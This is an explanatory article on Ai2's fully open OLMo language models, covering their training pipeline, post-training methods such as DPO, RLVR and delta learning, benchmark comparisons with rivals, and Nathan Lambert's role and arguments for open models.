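# Nathan Lambert and the OLMo Fully Open Language Models

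## What OLMo released and what Lambert did

OLMo, short for Open Language Model, is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle. Ai2 released the first OLMo models in February 2024 and the third generation, spelled Olmo 3, in November 2025. Many companies let people download their models, but Ai2 also publishes the text and software used to train its models, and hundreds or thousands of copies of them saved during training. Nathan Lambert worked at Ai2 from October 2023 to about 1 June 2026. Lambert led much of the family's post-training, which turns a raw model into a usable assistant, and explained the project to the public in the newsletter Interconnects.

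### How a language model is made

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It computes these probabilities using its weights, which are learned numbers. A "7B" model has about seven billion weights.

In pretraining, developers feed the model trillions of tokens, mostly from web pages. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) report in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* that this stage took 90 to 95 percent of the training computation for OLMo 2. The rest went to midtraining, which trains the model in the same way on a much smaller and better-chosen mix of strictly filtered web pages, academic papers, encyclopedia articles, and synthetic math problems meant to fix a weakness the team had noticed after pretraining. The team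 ran midtraining several times with the data in different random orders, then averaged the weights of the resulting models. Olmo 3 added a further stage of training on long documents, which raised the amount of text the model can handle at once from about 8,000 tokens to about 65,000.

All this produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant or a reasoning model, using example answers, comparisons between better and worse answers, and rewards for answers that a program can confirm.

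*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first 32B reasoning model took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors, with about 47 days for the base model and 9 for post-training. At $2 per processor-hour, that comes to $2.75 million. This is closer to the cost of repeating the training than of developing Olmo 3, because it excludes the research behind the recipe, which the team did on models of 7B or smaller.

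An outsider with just a model's weights can run it, train it further and study its internals, but can only guess what it was trained on. Publishing the training data lets outsiders check whether it contained a test question, a problem called contamination. Publishing the code lets them repeat a stage of the work with one change. To prepare Olmo 3's web text, for example, Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their filters for length, repetition, language and other properties kept 38.7 billion, and deleting exact duplicates left 12.7 billion. The filtering cost roughly $11,300 in rented computing, so someone who thinks a filter is too harsh could plausibly change it and run it again.

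Checkpoints are copies of a model saved during training. Researchers can use them to see when an ability or a memorized passage appears, or to start a new experiment from the middle of training. With *Accelerating the Science of Language Models*, Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) released more than 500 checkpoints for each of the first OLMo models, one for every 1,000 training steps, or about 4 billion tokens. They also released enough for anyone to reconstruct the exact contents and order of every batch, so a researcher can find the checkpoint where an ability first appears and see what data the model had been trained on by then.

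Training logs record how a run went, including where it went wrong, so researchers can trace problems that they couldn't trace from the weights alone. For example, the prediction error of an earlier OLMo model kept spiking during training. The OLMo 2 team at Ai2 looked up the batches where the spikes happened, found many long sequences of repeated text, and removed documents containing 32 or more repeats in a row. Walsh and colleagues found that this eliminated many of the spikes, but not all.

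Publication doesn't remove the need for hardware, and few university groups can use a thousand H100s for two months. Ai2 therefore also offers small samples of the Olmo 3 data for experiments on a smaller budget, with 150 billion tokens for pretraining and 10 billion for midtraining.

### Open-weight and fully open models

Most models that people call "open" are open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download but whose developers withhold the training data and the full recipe. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The missing information makes even simple comparisons difficult. When Walsh and colleagues tried to estimate how much computing each rival had used, Qwen's developers gave only a maximum of 18 trillion tokens for the Qwen 2.5 series and declined to give counts for each size. The team could not make an estimate for the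 models of the French company Mistral.

A fully open model comes with weights, training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. Pythia, a 2023 suite led by the research group EleutherAI, included all of these before OLMo did, and the LLM360 project was pursuing similar aims when OLMo appeared. Groeneveld and colleagues acknowledge both and make the narrower claim that OLMo brought fully open models closer to the ability of Llama 2. Later fully open models include SmolLM from the company Hugging Face, Marin from Stanford and Apertus from the Swiss AI initiative.

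There is a wide range between open-weight and fully open models. Nvidia, for example, publishes much but not all of the data behind its Nemotron models. Walsh and colleagues had a separate group for models with partly available data, while Ettinger and colleagues use only two groups and put Nemotron Nano with the open-weight models. Using two groups is defensible if the purpose is to search all of a model's training data, since a search of most of it can't establish that a passage was absent. But it understates Nemotron's value to someone who mainly wants good data to train on.

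Ai2 released the first OLMo under the Apache 2.0 license, which allows commercial use, and expressly let people train other models on OLMo's outputs. At the time, some developers of open-weight models forbade training other models on their models' outputs.

### The releases

| Release | Date | Size | Training tokens, base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | February 2024 | 1B | 2 trillion |
| | | 7B | 2.46 trillion |
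| OLMoE | September 2024 | 6.9B, of which 1.3B active | 5.1 trillion |
| OLMo 2 | November 2024 | 7B | 4.05 trillion |
| | | 13B | 5.6 trillion |
| | March 2025 | 32B | 6.6 trillion |
| | May 2025 | 1B | about 4 trillion |
| Olmo 3 | 20 November 2025 | 7B | about 6.1 trillion |
| | | 32B | about 5.8 trillion |
| Olmo 3.1 | 12 December 2025 | 32B | same base model as Olmo 3 |

(The counts for OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 include every midtraining run. OLMo 2 13B, for example, had 5 trillion tokens of pretraining and another 600 billion across four midtraining runs.)

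The first OLMo was more useful for research than as a model. The 7B version averaged 69.3 on eight commonsense tests, close to the 70.5 of Llama 2 7B. But Walsh and colleagues later measured its score at 28.3 on MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions where guessing earns 25. The original report listed training logs and a chat version as future releases. A revised 7B model released in April 2024, with a better data mix, scored 54.3 on MMLU. OLMo 2 7B reached 63.7, close to the 66.9 of Llama 3.1 8B, which used about four times as much training computation.

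OLMoE, a side branch of OLMo, uses a different design called a mixture of experts. Each layer contains 64 small subnetworks, the experts, and a router picks 8 of them for each token, so the model uses only 1.3 billion of its 6.9 billion weights on each token. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) found in *Open Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* that such models train about twice as fast as ordinary ones with the same number of active weights. Running OLMoE takes about as much compute as running a 1B model, but it needs the memory of a 7B one.

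With the third generation, Ai2 began to speak of releasing the "model flow", which its *Olmo 3* announcement defines as every stage, checkpoint, dataset and dependency that goes into making the model. Olmo 3 had four lines: Base; Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers; Instruct, which answers directly; and RL Zero, a 7B research model that goes from the base model straight to reinforcement learning. Olmo 3.1 followed three weeks later. For its Think model, the team continued the earlier reinforcement learning run for 21 more days on 224 processors. The update also added the first 32B Instruct model of this generation.

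### The Olmo 3 base model against its rivals

Ettinger and colleagues compared the 32B base model with about a dozen others. The table gives their scores for two fully open models and one open-weight rival as of late 2025. The top five rows are averages over the test suite the team built to guide its decisions. The bottom four are tests the team set aside and did not run on Olmo 3 until after release.

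| | Olmo 3 32B | Marin 32B | Apertus 70B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 61.9 | 49.3 | 39.7 | 64.7 |
| Code | 39.7 | 30.8 | 23.3 | 48.3 |
| Multiple choice, science | 74.5 | 75.9 | 70.0 | 82.2 |
| Multiple choice, other | 85.6 | 84.5 | 78.5 | 89.3 |
| Questions with free answers | 79.8 | 80.3 | 75.0 | 68.5 |
| Held out: DeepMind Math | 29.6 | 26.7 | 20.1 | 40.7 |
| Held out: LBPP (code) | 21.8 | 17.3 | 8.1 | 40.3 |
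| Held out: BBH (reasoning) | 77.6 | 70.1 | 58.8 | 81.1 |
| Held out: MMLU Pro | 49.7 | 48.1 | 39.6 | 61.1 |

Olmo 3 does best among the fully open models compared here, and it beats Apertus in every comparison at less than half the size. Its lead over Marin is mostly in math and code, and the two are about level on knowledge questions. Ettinger and colleagues describe Olmo 3's leads in math and code over the other fully open 32B models as double-digit, but only two of the four are. It leads Marin by 12.6 points in math and 8.9 in code, and OLMo 2 32B by 8.0 in math and 19.2 in code.

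Olmo 3 compares less well with Qwen 2.5 than the top row suggests. It trails by under 3 points on the math tests that the team tuned against, but by 11 on the math test it had set aside. On held-out code, Qwen scores nearly twice as high. Some of that gap may reflect how Qwen was developed, since nobody outside Alibaba knows which tests its developers tracked or what was in its training data. Qwen loses only one row, probably more because of answer format than knowledge. On SQuAD, a reading test, it scores 97.9 when it can choose from a list and 64.9 when it has to write the answer out. Qwen 2.5 was also trained on up to three times as many tokens as Olmo 3.

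The claim that Olmo 3 is the best fully open base model also needs to be qualified by size. LLM360's 70B model K2-V2, in a checkpoint uploaded in January 2026, scores 72.9 on the same math suite, 11 points above Olmo 3, and roughly matches it on code.

### Lambert's part

Lambert trained in electrical engineering and turned to AI during a doctorate at Berkeley. In May 2022 Lambert joined Hugging Face and, after the release of ChatGPT, wrote a widely read post there on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training. In *Farewell Ai2*, published on Interconnects on leaving Ai2, Lambert describes the move there as largely an accident, the result of meeting Ai2 researcher Luca Soldaini at a machine-learning conference in Hawaii in the summer of 2023. Lambert started that October.

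Lambert played a small part in the first OLMo. Lambert writes of having "squeaked onto the papers" by being helpful and doing some basic post-training. Groeneveld and colleagues likewise list Lambert as one of eight contributors to model adaptation, their term for post-training. They name Hannaneh Hajishirzi and Noah A. Smith as the project's leaders.

That changed in the summer of 2024, when Lambert began recruiting colleagues for what became Tülu 3, a post-training recipe meant to beat Meta's post-training of the same Llama 3 base model. Lambert is the main source for who started the project, but Walsh and colleagues cite the Tülu 3 paper with Lambert as first author, which is consistent with that account. Much of the job was management, and Ai2 gave Lambert an award called "The Cat Herder". In Interconnects' *OLMo 2 and building effective teams for training language models*, Lambert puts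 the team at about 20 people, against 200 at Meta, and describes arguing for weeks for more preference data (pairs of better and worse answers) before the team scaled it up and scores rose.

The Tülu 3 recipe then carried over to OLMo 2, where Lambert is one of 13 people credited with the instruct models. He is not among the 18 people credited with developing the base models. That group includes Pete Walsh, Soldaini, Dirk Groeneveld and Kyle Lo, who head the OLMo 2 author list.

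Olmo 3 lists its 67 authors alphabetically, so the contribution statement is a better guide to who did what. It credits Hajishirzi, Lo, Soldaini, Lambert and Pradeep Dasigi with technical leadership across the project. It also lists Lambert under post-training methods and under data for midtraining and post-training, but not under base-model training or evaluation. It is therefore fair to say that Lambert led post-training from Tülu 3 onward, as long as one also credits Dasigi and the 14 others on the Olmo 3 post-training methods list.

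Lambert also did work that such statements don't record. Lambert coached Ai2 on how to release models, beginning with Tülu 2 in 2023, and wrote about the releases as they happened. In the OLMo 2 post, published on release day, Lambert wrote that about half the gains from reinforcement learning had arrived overnight because the team let more runs continue, a detail that announcements usually leave out. Ai2 had wanted to release Olmo 3 by June or July 2025, but the release was delayed. By Lambert's account, the delay came with a slim chance to train a bigger model, which the team took.

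This visibility leaves less credit for everyone else, as Lambert concedes in Interconnects: "I often think I get more recognition than I deserve for Ai2's success." People had told Lambert that nobody would know of Ai2 without the newsletter, a claim Lambert calls overblown but partly true. For the base models, the contribution statements support Lambert's view of getting too much recognition. After Olmo 3, Lambert never got another large post-training project started at Ai2, and left about six months later.

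## How the models were post-trained

Ai2 developed its post-training recipe on Meta's models before applying it to its own. Tülu 3, released in November 2024, started from the base versions of Llama 3.1, as Meta's own assistants had, so any difference in results between them had to come from post-training. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tülu 3* that none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, had released its post-training data at the time.

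The recipe has three training stages: supervised finetuning (SFT) on example answers, direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for answers that a program verifies as correct.

### Example answers and preference pairs

The SFT data for Tülu 3 contained about 939,000 prompts. Some came from real conversations with chatbots and some from public datasets, and language models wrote the rest. To get varied problems, the team gave GPT-4o short descriptions of imaginary people, from a pool of about 250,000, and asked it to write a problem suited to each one. GPT-4o also wrote the math solutions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the Python programs. Data aimed at one skill mostly helped that skill. Without the math data, the 8B model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell from 76.2 to 64.1,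 while most other scores changed little.

For DPO, the team collected answers to each prompt from four models and had GPT-4o rate them from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the "chosen" one, and a random lower-rated answer became the "rejected" one. This gave about 271,000 pairs for the 8B model. Training then minimizes this loss:

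$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with current weights $\theta$ assigns to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under a frozen copy of the model from before DPO. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. With a larger $\beta$, the model doesn't have to move as far from the frozen copy to lower the loss.

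The two models are identical when training starts, so both logarithms are 0, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, and the loss is about 0.69. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. It depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it can fall even if both answers become less likely.

Tülu 3 used a variant of DPO that divides each logarithm by the number of tokens in the answer, because judges tend to prefer long answers and the model would otherwise learn to be wordy. The team also tried PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm that needs a separate reward model. PPO scored slightly lower and took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took 4 hours on one.

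### Rewards that a program can check

In the third stage the model writes answers itself, and a program checks them. The objective is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[v(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

The first term is the average reward over answers $y$ that the current model writes to prompt $x$. The verifier $v(x,y)$ returns a fixed reward if the answer is correct (10 in Tülu 3) and 0 otherwise. The second term penalizes drift from the starting model, which is now the DPO model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the current model's own answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers and grows as those probabilities diverge. $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty and is chosen separately from the $\beta$ in DPO.

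The verifiers were simple programs. For GSM8K, the verifier took the last number in the answer and compared it with the known solution. Other prompts contained instructions that a few lines of code could test, such as to write exactly three paragraphs. The whole set had about 30,000 prompts, half of them math. When the team lowered $\beta$ and let the model drift further from its starting point, the average score across all tests usually dropped.

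Lambert and colleagues named RLVR and call it a novel method, but they also describe it as a simplified form of earlier methods for training models on their own correct reasoning or on feedback from running code. Others had already used the same kind of reward for math alone. Their contribution was to use it as one stage in training a general assistant, on more than one kind of task.

### Scores after each stage

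Walsh and colleagues post-trained OLMo 2 using the same recipe with small changes. They collected the preference answers only from models with permissive licenses, but kept GPT-4o as the judge. They tried removing the multilingual data, since OLMo 2 isn't meant to be multilingual, but the average score fell by about half a point. For the 1B and 32B models, they kept a synthetic math problem only if a majority of five attempts gave the same answer.

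| | Tülu 3 8B: SFT | DPO | RLVR | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | OLMo 2 13B: SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 62.9 | 56.6 | 62.0 | 63.4 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 83.4 | 76.3 | 82.3 | 87.4 |
| MATH (harder problems) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 42.5 | 29.5 | 35.2 | 39.2 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 80.6 | 68.6 | 80.2 | 82.6 |
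| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 24.2 | 11.5 | 38.3 | 39.5 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 65.9 | 68.7 | 68.2 | 71.2 | 68.0 | 67.9 | 68.5 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 75.2 | 94.3 | 90.3 | 89.7 |

(The averages cover 12 tests for Tülu 3 and Llama and 10 for OLMo 2, so they are not comparable across the two families.)

Tülu 3 beat Meta's version on average, but most of its lead comes from the safety test and AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges chat answers. Without those two tests, the 8B model's lead shrinks from 2.2 points to about 0.5, and the 70B models score about the same. So the results suggest that a small team could match Meta's post-training, but they are weaker evidence that it had found a much better method.

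After SFT, DPO accounts for most of the improvement in both Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. RLVR added 0.4 points to the average for Tülu 3 8B, nothing for the 70B version, and 1.4 for OLMo 2 13B. The 8B and 13B models gained mostly on GSM8K, MATH and IFEval, and the RLVR prompts came from the training sets of the first two and the types of instruction in the third. For Tülu 3 8B, the team then picked the checkpoint that did best on MATH and IFEval, which probably inflates those two scores slightly. Safety scores fell at each stage after SFT.

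### Olmo 3 and the Dolci data

Olmo 3 kept the three stages but replaced most of the data with a new collection called Dolci, which has separate sets for the Think and Instruct models.

The SFT set for Think has about 2.3 million examples, each with a long passage of reasoning before the answer. Alibaba's QwQ-32B generated the reasoning for math, code and precise instructions, and DeepSeek R1 generated it for chat, safety and most of the rest. Many prompts appear up to 16 times with different answers. Ai2 filtered out unfinished or repetitive reasoning, code that failed its tests, and answers that mentioned other developers.

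The Instruct data includes about 228,000 examples of using tools such as web search. Ettinger and colleagues found that starting Instruct from the Think model after SFT, instead of from the base model, raised the average score by 3.3 points in a 7B test and barely changed answer length. For chat prompts, they also dropped preference pairs whose answers differed by more than 100 tokens, since the model would otherwise learn to favor longer answers. That lowered some math scores after DPO but led to a better model after reinforcement learning.

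### Delta learning

To build the preference pairs for Olmo 3 Think, the team took the chosen answer for each of 200,000 prompts from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen 3 0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of the size. They assumed the larger model's answer was better, so they didn't need a judge to compare the two.

The idea comes from Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), whose paper *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* argues that a model can improve by learning the difference (the delta) between two answers, even if neither is better than what it can already write. In one experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which averaged 63.9 on eight tests, on pairs of answers from weaker models. SFT on the better answer in each pair cut the average to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5. This makes sense because the DPO loss depends on how the two answers compare and doesn't train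 the model to imitate the chosen one.

A toy experiment shows the effect more starkly, and shows that it can go too far. A 3B Llama model used 5.9 bold section headings per answer on average. After SFT on answers with three headings, it used 4.4. After DPO that preferred three headings over two, it used 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference cut the number to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it at 6.1. The model had learned to use more headings without learning a limit. Something similar may explain why more preference data eventually hurt Olmo 3. In tests for the Instruct model, chat and logic scores peaked at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, so the team tuned the amount of data.

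Geng and colleagues then rebuilt the DPO stage of Tülu 3 8B using answers from a 3B and a 1.5B model. Their version matched the original's performance on 11 tests. Generating the answers took about 6 percent as much computation, and they did not need the GPT-4o ratings, which cost roughly $10,000.

For Olmo 3, the team tested the method on a 7B model that averaged 70.3 after SFT. More SFT on Qwen 3 32B's answers lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. This supports the recipe, but it isn't a clean test of the hypothesis, because Qwen 3 32B averages 83.2 on the same tests and so isn't a weak teacher. Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that its answers were still worse than those the model had already seen in SFT.

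The size of the quality gap between the preferred and rejected answers seems to matter. When the team updated the old method for Instruct with a better judge and stronger models, the average score was no better than with the OLMo 2 data (55.4 against 55.5), probably because all the answers were good. Ensuring that weak models contributed some of the answers, and always rejecting the worst one, raised the average to 57.4. Using only pairs of large-model and small-model answers gave 57.6, and combining both kinds of pairs gave 60.4.

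### Reinforcement learning in Olmo 3

Tülu 3 used RLVR for math and for following precise instructions. Olmo 3 added code and general chat. A program checks the code by running it against test cases. No program can confirm a chat answer, so Qwen 3 32B scores each one between 0 and 1. The chat rewards are therefore not verifiable in the original sense.

The algorithm also changed, from PPO to a modified form of GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same problem, and each answer $i$ gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average:

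$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model writes eight answers, and the two right ones earn 1 while the six wrong ones earn 0. The mean is 0.25, so each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

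Standard GRPO also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Olmo 3's training omits this step because it gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always or nearly never solves. For example, if one answer in eight is right, the division would raise its advantage from 0.875 to about 2.6, but if four are right, it would raise the advantage of each from 0.5 to 1.

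The algorithm also omits the KL penalty. It still limits how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability, but nothing keeps the model close to its starting point over a long run. Ettinger and colleagues report that removing the penalty did not destabilize training or make the model overfit its rewards. But they found that training on precise instructions alone hurt chat scores, and that mixing in the other kinds of task prevented this.

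Most of the compute goes to generating answers, which average over 10,000 tokens for the Think models and can reach 32,000. For the 32B model, 20 machines generated answers while 8 did the training, and those 8 were idle three-quarters of the time. The system is asynchronous, so the two groups work at the same time instead of taking turns. A machine generating answers starts a new one as soon as it finishes the last, and can receive updated weights in the middle of an answer. In a small benchmark, these and other engineering changes raised the speed from 881 to 2,949 tokens per second.

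Discarding groups with zero advantage leaves a smaller batch, and the batch shrinks further as the model improves, because there are more problems that it solves every time. An earlier method generated three times as many prompts as it needed, without a guarantee that enough would be useful. Olmo 3 uses what the team calls active sampling, which discards the zero-advantage groups and draws replacements from the stream of finished answers until the batch is full. In a test on math problems, this kept the batches full and made the training loss much steadier.

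### Olmo 3 Think against Qwen 3

| | SFT | DPO | Think 3 | Think 3.1 | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 tests | 69.7 | 71.7 | 73.4 | 76.3 | 74.8 |
| AIME 2025 (contest math) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 88.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 | 37.3 |
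| MMLU (knowledge) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 88.8 |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 55.7 | 57.6 | 58.1 | 56.7 | 67.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 | 75.6 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 | 69.0 |

The first 32B Think model was 1.4 points behind Qwen 3 32B on average. Olmo 3.1, after 2,300 steps of reinforcement learning instead of 750, was 1.6 points ahead, but without IFBench and safety it is about 1.2 points behind. The IFBench result also needs a caveat, because some of Olmo 3's training prompts used constraints from that benchmark's training set. Olmo 3.1 is clearly ahead on contest math and clearly behind on science questions, logic puzzles and programming. These results are mixed, but strong given that Qwen 3 was trained on about six times as many tokens.

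The separate stages seem to be worth having. In a 7B experiment, a model post-trained with SFT alone averaged 70.1. Adding DPO raised this to 72.7, adding RLVR instead raised it to 71.9, and adding both raised it to 74.1. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be partly noise.

Reinforcement learning had an even larger effect on the 32B Instruct model, whose AIME 2025 score rose from 8.2 after SFT to 23.3 after DPO and 57.9 after reinforcement learning. Qwen 3 32B scores 21.3 with its thinking mode off. Some of the gain from reinforcement learning may come from longer answers, since the team let the model write up to 16,000 tokens during this stage and notes that AIME scores rise with length.

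### Learning from models with secret data

One objection to calling Olmo 3 fully open is that it was trained partly on the output of models that are not, including QwQ-32B and R1. Nobody outside Alibaba and DeepSeek knows what those two models were trained on. If Olmo 3 Think has an odd way of checking its work, or a subtle political slant, the cause may be in data that Ai2 has never seen.

The *Olmo 3* paper names QwQ, R1 and the Qwen 3 models as sources of data, along with GPT-4.1, which wrote test cases for code and many of the Instruct answers, and GPT-5, which produced examples of web searches. It also describes removing reasoning that contained many Chinese characters or reflected "Chinese political values". The team evidently knew that a teacher model's traits could carry over, but filters like these catch only the traits someone thought to look for.

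Contamination can get through in the same way. The team's tools search the training data for test questions by matching runs of eight tokens, and Lambert and colleagues designed the Tülu 3 check to compare prompts, not answers. A teacher model that had memorized solutions to a test could plausibly pass on those methods in its answers to other problems.

Researchers can still search the released data, compare checkpoints, and see which model wrote a given answer. They can also replace one teacher's answers with another's and retrain the model, which would show whether a behavior came from the first teacher. None of this is possible with Qwen 3 itself. The reinforcement learning stage trains the model on its own answers, so the gains from this stage in math and code don't come from copying a teacher, although the model's style of reasoning largely does.

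Ettinger and colleagues say that people can trace Olmo 3's reasoning back to its original training data. The release does let people trace it to the text Olmo 3 was trained on, but not find out why QwQ wrote what it did. Delta learning might avoid part of this problem by using an open model's answers as the chosen ones and a smaller open model's as the rejected ones. When Geng and colleagues tried something similar, pairing Llama 3.1 8B's own answers with those of a 3B Llama, the average score rose by only 0.4 points. So far, the large gains in open reasoning models have depended on closed teachers.

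## Lambert's case for fully open models, and studies that test it

Lambert has argued for years that science, safety and government all need models like OLMo. Interconnects' *Why I build open language models*, from October 2024, is an early full statement of the case. He returned to it in the farewell post of June 2026, and again that October in *Open Language Models* (2026), a guest lecture to an AI safety class at Harvard.

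The lecture sorts supporters of open models by motive. Some want to make money, some want scientific progress, some fear that a few companies will hold too much power, and some think nobody should control such an important technology. Lambert says his own motive is scientific progress, arguing that education and research depend on open source and that both help safety in the long run.

### Four premises

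The argument has four premises, and a reader could accept some and reject others.

One argument for fully open models is that outsiders need the training data to check many claims about training. If a model's math scores jump after reinforcement learning, it may have learned to reason better or to recite solutions from its pretraining data. When Olmo 3 came out, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that an open model would help answer such questions, which had plagued results on Qwen.

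Another argument is that regulators should be able to examine AI systems directly, without relying on access that a company arranges. This is a sensible aim, but OLMo only partly serves it. Publishing OLMo's data doesn't give regulators access to Claude or GPT, but it lets them learn how training works before they write rules about it, for example by looking at what a data filter removes.

Lambert also argues that closed development concentrates power. In 2024 the main worry was Meta, then the dominant developer of open-weight models. Meta had a commercial reason to give models away, since free models weaken competitors that sell theirs, but it could stop at any time. A published recipe remains available even if its developer loses interest. Lambert claims only that publishing recipes would let everyone see the decisions, not control them, since few organizations can afford to train a large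 model. In the farewell post, Lambert also worries about "myopia in studying frontier safety", presumably meaning that a few companies choose which safety questions get asked.

Finally, Lambert thinks the public needs scientists who don't work for the companies selling AI. Lambert argues on Interconnects that academic researchers used to work at the cutting edge of new technologies and explain them to everyone else, but that much of this knowledge is now held within an industry many people distrust. Lambert admits to nearly taking an industry job in 2026 and doesn't blame those who do. Lambert instead started Trillium Labs, a nonprofit for post-training research, as *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (2026) mentions.

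Open weights would largely satisfy three of these premises. A regulator can test Qwen without asking Alibaba, a small company can run it without paying Alibaba, and a professor can study it without working there. So the case for also publishing the data rests mostly on the premise about checking claims.

### OLMo as research infrastructure

Lambert describes the OLMo models more as "research infrastructure" than as products. In this view, most of their value comes from studies that other people do with them, which is why Ai2 spends so much effort on documentation and on maintaining huge datasets. Lambert calls this work "white rice research", meaning that it is plain, not very novel, and necessary. According to the farewell post, researchers have far more specific questions about training than Ai2 could answer, and a public recipe lets them find the answers on their own.

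If this is right, it matters less that Olmo 3 trails Qwen on some tests. Someone studying how midtraining data affects reinforcement learning needs to know what the data was and can accept a slightly weaker model. But the findings still have to apply to stronger models, and Lambert concedes that fully open post-training recipes are about as far behind as they have ever been.

In *The World Is Something We Make* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Ben Recht makes a similar case from history, arguing that the field advanced because people shared datasets, code and benchmarks. He traces this practice to work on handwritten digit recognition at Bell Labs in the 1960s. The same openness let outsiders audit the results. Closed labs have progressed quickly since they stopped sharing, so this history is better evidence that openness allows auditing than that it drives progress.

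### The view that open weights are enough

Researchers often work with models without seeing their training data. In a Harvard lecture, Lambert listed Pythia and OLMo among the key models for research, along with a separate group of open-weight models that included Meta's OPT, three generations of Llama, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5. Much of the work on reinforcement learning for math uses Qwen 2.5.

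Many studies need only the weights. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), for instance, looks inside Qwen's layers for shortcuts that retrieve stored answers. Popular open-weight models are also often stronger than fully open ones, and results on them are easy to compare with earlier work. They are the only sensible choice for some safety questions, such as whether users can trick Qwen into giving dangerous instructions.

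A commenter on Lambert's 2024 post, who had used OLMo checkpoints in research, gave a good reply to this view: once Llama's weights are public, releasing OLMo too makes little difference to bad actors but an enormous difference to researchers. How much it helps researchers depends on what they have managed to learn from the data and checkpoints.

### Random rewards and memorized tests

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models with RLVR but replaced the correct rewards with useless ones, including rewards assigned at random. Lambert is one of the 14 authors. Correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 29.1 points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. Useless rewards that worked on Qwen often did not improve Llama 3 or OLMo 2. A researcher who tested a new training method only on Qwen could therefore have credited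 it with gains that random rewards would also have produced.

Random rewards favor good and bad answers equally, so one would expect them to have no effect on average. Shao and colleagues trace the gains to clipping, the rule in GRPO that limits how much one update can gain by changing a token's probability. Let $r$ be the token's new probability divided by its old one, and let $\varepsilon$ set the width of the allowed band. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give the average push on $r$ under random rewards as

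$$G(r) = \begin{cases} +\mu & \text{if } r < 1-\varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon \le r \le 1+\varepsilon \\ -\mu & \text{if } r > 1+\varepsilon \end{cases}$$

where $\mu$ is a positive number. Inside the band, upward and downward pushes cancel out. Outside it, clipping removes the pushes that would move the token further away and keeps those that bring it back. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token that starts at a probability of 0.5 has a band from 0.4 to 0.6 and can drift out on either side. A token that starts at 0.85 has a band from 0.68 to 1.02. Its probability can't exceed 1, so it never crosses the top of the band, and the average push on it is never downward.

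Random rewards can therefore strengthen whatever the model was already likely to write. Shao and colleagues point to Qwen's tendency to reason in code without running it, which rose in frequency from 65 percent to over 90 percent with spurious rewards.

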